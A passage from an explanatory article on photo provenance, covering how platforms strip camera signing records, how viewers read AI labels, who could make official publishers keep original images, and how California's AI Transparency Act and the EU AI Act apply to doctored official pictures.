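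All of these tests used AI-generated files, not photographs from signing cameras. A signing camera stores its manifest in the same way, so platforms probably remove that too. The flood-wall picture would then lose the department's name, any outside timestamp and the camera's thumbnail of the crack.

Platforms' own rules don't ensure that AI content is labeled. X, where the White House posted its altered arrest photograph, is the only one of the four platforms in the September study that doesn't explicitly require creators to label AI content, although it prohibits some manipulated media. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts by hand. Only a third of the deepfakes they identified in politically or socially sensitive contexts had a label from the platform, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

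### What viewers make of labels

People can't use a label they don't see. Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in a post's description, one or two clicks away. YouTube's "captured with a camera" notice is also in the expanded description, and at launch it worked only with certain cameras, software and apps, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024).

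Research on people who do see the labels is mixed. In the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review, AI labels can help people recognise AI content, and users generally want them, but people are often confused about what they mean. Labels can also make people doubt true claims that come with AI pictures, and believe misleading AI pictures that have no label. The review covers AI labels, so it is only indirect evidence about camera credentials. But if viewers expect a warning on false pictures, a doctored picture without one may look more trustworthy than it did before labels existed.

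Viewers may dismiss a genuine picture because it has no credentials. C2PA warns against this, since some creators have good reasons to avoid its tools. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats the origin of such a picture as unresolved, and recommends records that people can inspect and challenge rather than a simple badge. Ordinary viewers probably won't be that careful. Golaszewski and colleagues criticise promotional material that overstates what C2PA can do, because it encourages policymakers and the public to trust provenance signals too much.

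Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Viewers would then see fewer misleading credentials, but pictures from many ordinary cameras would have no visible credential. They acknowledge that this could discredit those pictures and call for research on how to display results without doing so.

Partial adoption may favour a dishonest institution. The water department can buy signing cameras and a named certificate, while a resident who photographs the crack probably has a phone that does not sign photos. Viewers would then see a credential only on the false picture.

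### Who could make an institution bind itself

Institutions have a reason to sign what they publish, because it helps people recognise impersonators. The British government gave roughly that reason for its trial. Institutions have much less reason to release camera originals, log every version or send hashes to outsiders, since these measures mainly help people who want to catch them out. Even an honest department would create permanent evidence of its mistakes.

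An honest institution might voluntarily commit to keeping provenance records to distinguish itself from dishonest ones. If enough institutions did, refusing would start to look suspicious, but missing records are still too common for that. Someone outside the institution would also need to check these commitments and respond when they lapse.

Courts can demand originals and, in many legal systems, hold it against a party that destroyed evidence it should have kept. That gives an institution a reason to keep files it expects to need in a lawsuit. But courts usually act after a dispute has begun, and most official pictures never reach court.

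Buyers and publishers can act earlier. In March 2024 the Associated Press, AFP, Reuters and Getty Images withdrew a family portrait issued by Kensington Palace after finding signs of editing, and the Princess of Wales apologised the next day. The agencies had leverage because the palace wanted them to distribute the picture. Agencies could require a signed camera file with every official handout, which would expose alterations that leave no visible flaws. This would not stop an institution from posting directly to social media, as the White House did.

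A city council that pays for the water department's cameras could require the department to deposit hashes with an outside witness as a condition of the funding. This would work best if the council, not the department, chose the witness. Legislators have the widest power but have mostly used it on technology companies.

### California's law

California's AI Transparency Act has applied to makers of AI systems since August 2026. In 2025 the legislature passed AB 853, which added duties for platforms and camera makers (text in AGORA, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, 2025). On 30 September 2026 the state enacted another amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. It extends the act to smaller AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). SB 1000's text, as published by CalMatters (2026), revises some shared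 definitions but does not amend the sections on platforms and cameras.

From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. They must tell users whether such data and any digital signatures are available, and let them inspect the data. They also may not knowingly strip the data or signatures, "to the extent technically feasible".

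The law requires platforms to pass on capture records, but the requirement has gaps. It protects information about the device and the content's authenticity, but not details that could be linked to a particular user, so a platform might remove a photographer's location. That makes sense for privacy, but a camera signs both kinds of data together, so careless removal can invalidate the record. The law also doesn't forbid platforms to recompress pictures, after which the old manifest fails validation unless the platform adds a new record of the change.

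Makers of cameras and phones first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028 must give users the option of an embedded record of the maker, the model and the time, and must include such records by default. This requirement doesn't explicitly call for a signature, and it applies only as far as is technically feasible. Devices already in use are exempt, so unsigned pictures will remain common for years after that date.

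The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists a requirement to label all content from recording devices as "real". The enacted text doesn't use that word, but under it platforms are supposed to give users enough information to identify a picture's "authenticity". A capture record can't provide that information for a photograph of a screen.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. But these duties don't apply to a city department, police force or newspaper merely because it publishes pictures. A city water department could remove the camera's provenance record before uploading a picture, and the platform would still comply because it would have no record to pass on.

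### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the output, and requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to visibly disclose it. Both requirements generally took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market.

Neither duty requires anyone to create or pass on a camera's record. The separate Digital Services Act covers platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lists prominent labels on realistic fabricated content as one way to reduce risks to society, but does not make them compulsory. Its election guidelines recommend that platforms keep such labels on reshared posts, but don't extend this to records from signing cameras.

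| Rule | In force from | Must anyone pass on capture records? | Does it bind an official publisher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, large platforms | 1 January 2027 | Yes, where technically feasible | No |
| California, new cameras and phones | 1 January 2028 | No, it covers only making them | No |
| EU AI Act, providers of AI systems | 2 August 2026 | No | Only if it provides such a system |
| EU AI Act, users of AI systems | 2 August 2026 | No | Yes, if it publishes its own AI deepfakes |
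| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | August 2023 | No | No |

Of the duties in the table, only the duty to disclose deepfakes covers what a dishonest public body does, because the AI Act counts public authorities among the users of AI systems. Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, as Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise them, cropping and colour adjustment are standard edits, but changing a face or removing an object is not. The publisher's intention doesn't matter. A European ministry that used AI to add tears to an arrest photograph would very probably have to disclose it, and so would a water department that used AI to remove a crack from a photograph.

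The duty does not apply to a colleague who removes the crack with an ordinary retouching brush, because the AI Act covers only AI systems. It also exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, which could matter when the publisher is a police force. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The rule also relies on the publisher to disclose its own deception, so an outsider still needs the original picture or another recording to show that a disclosure was missing.
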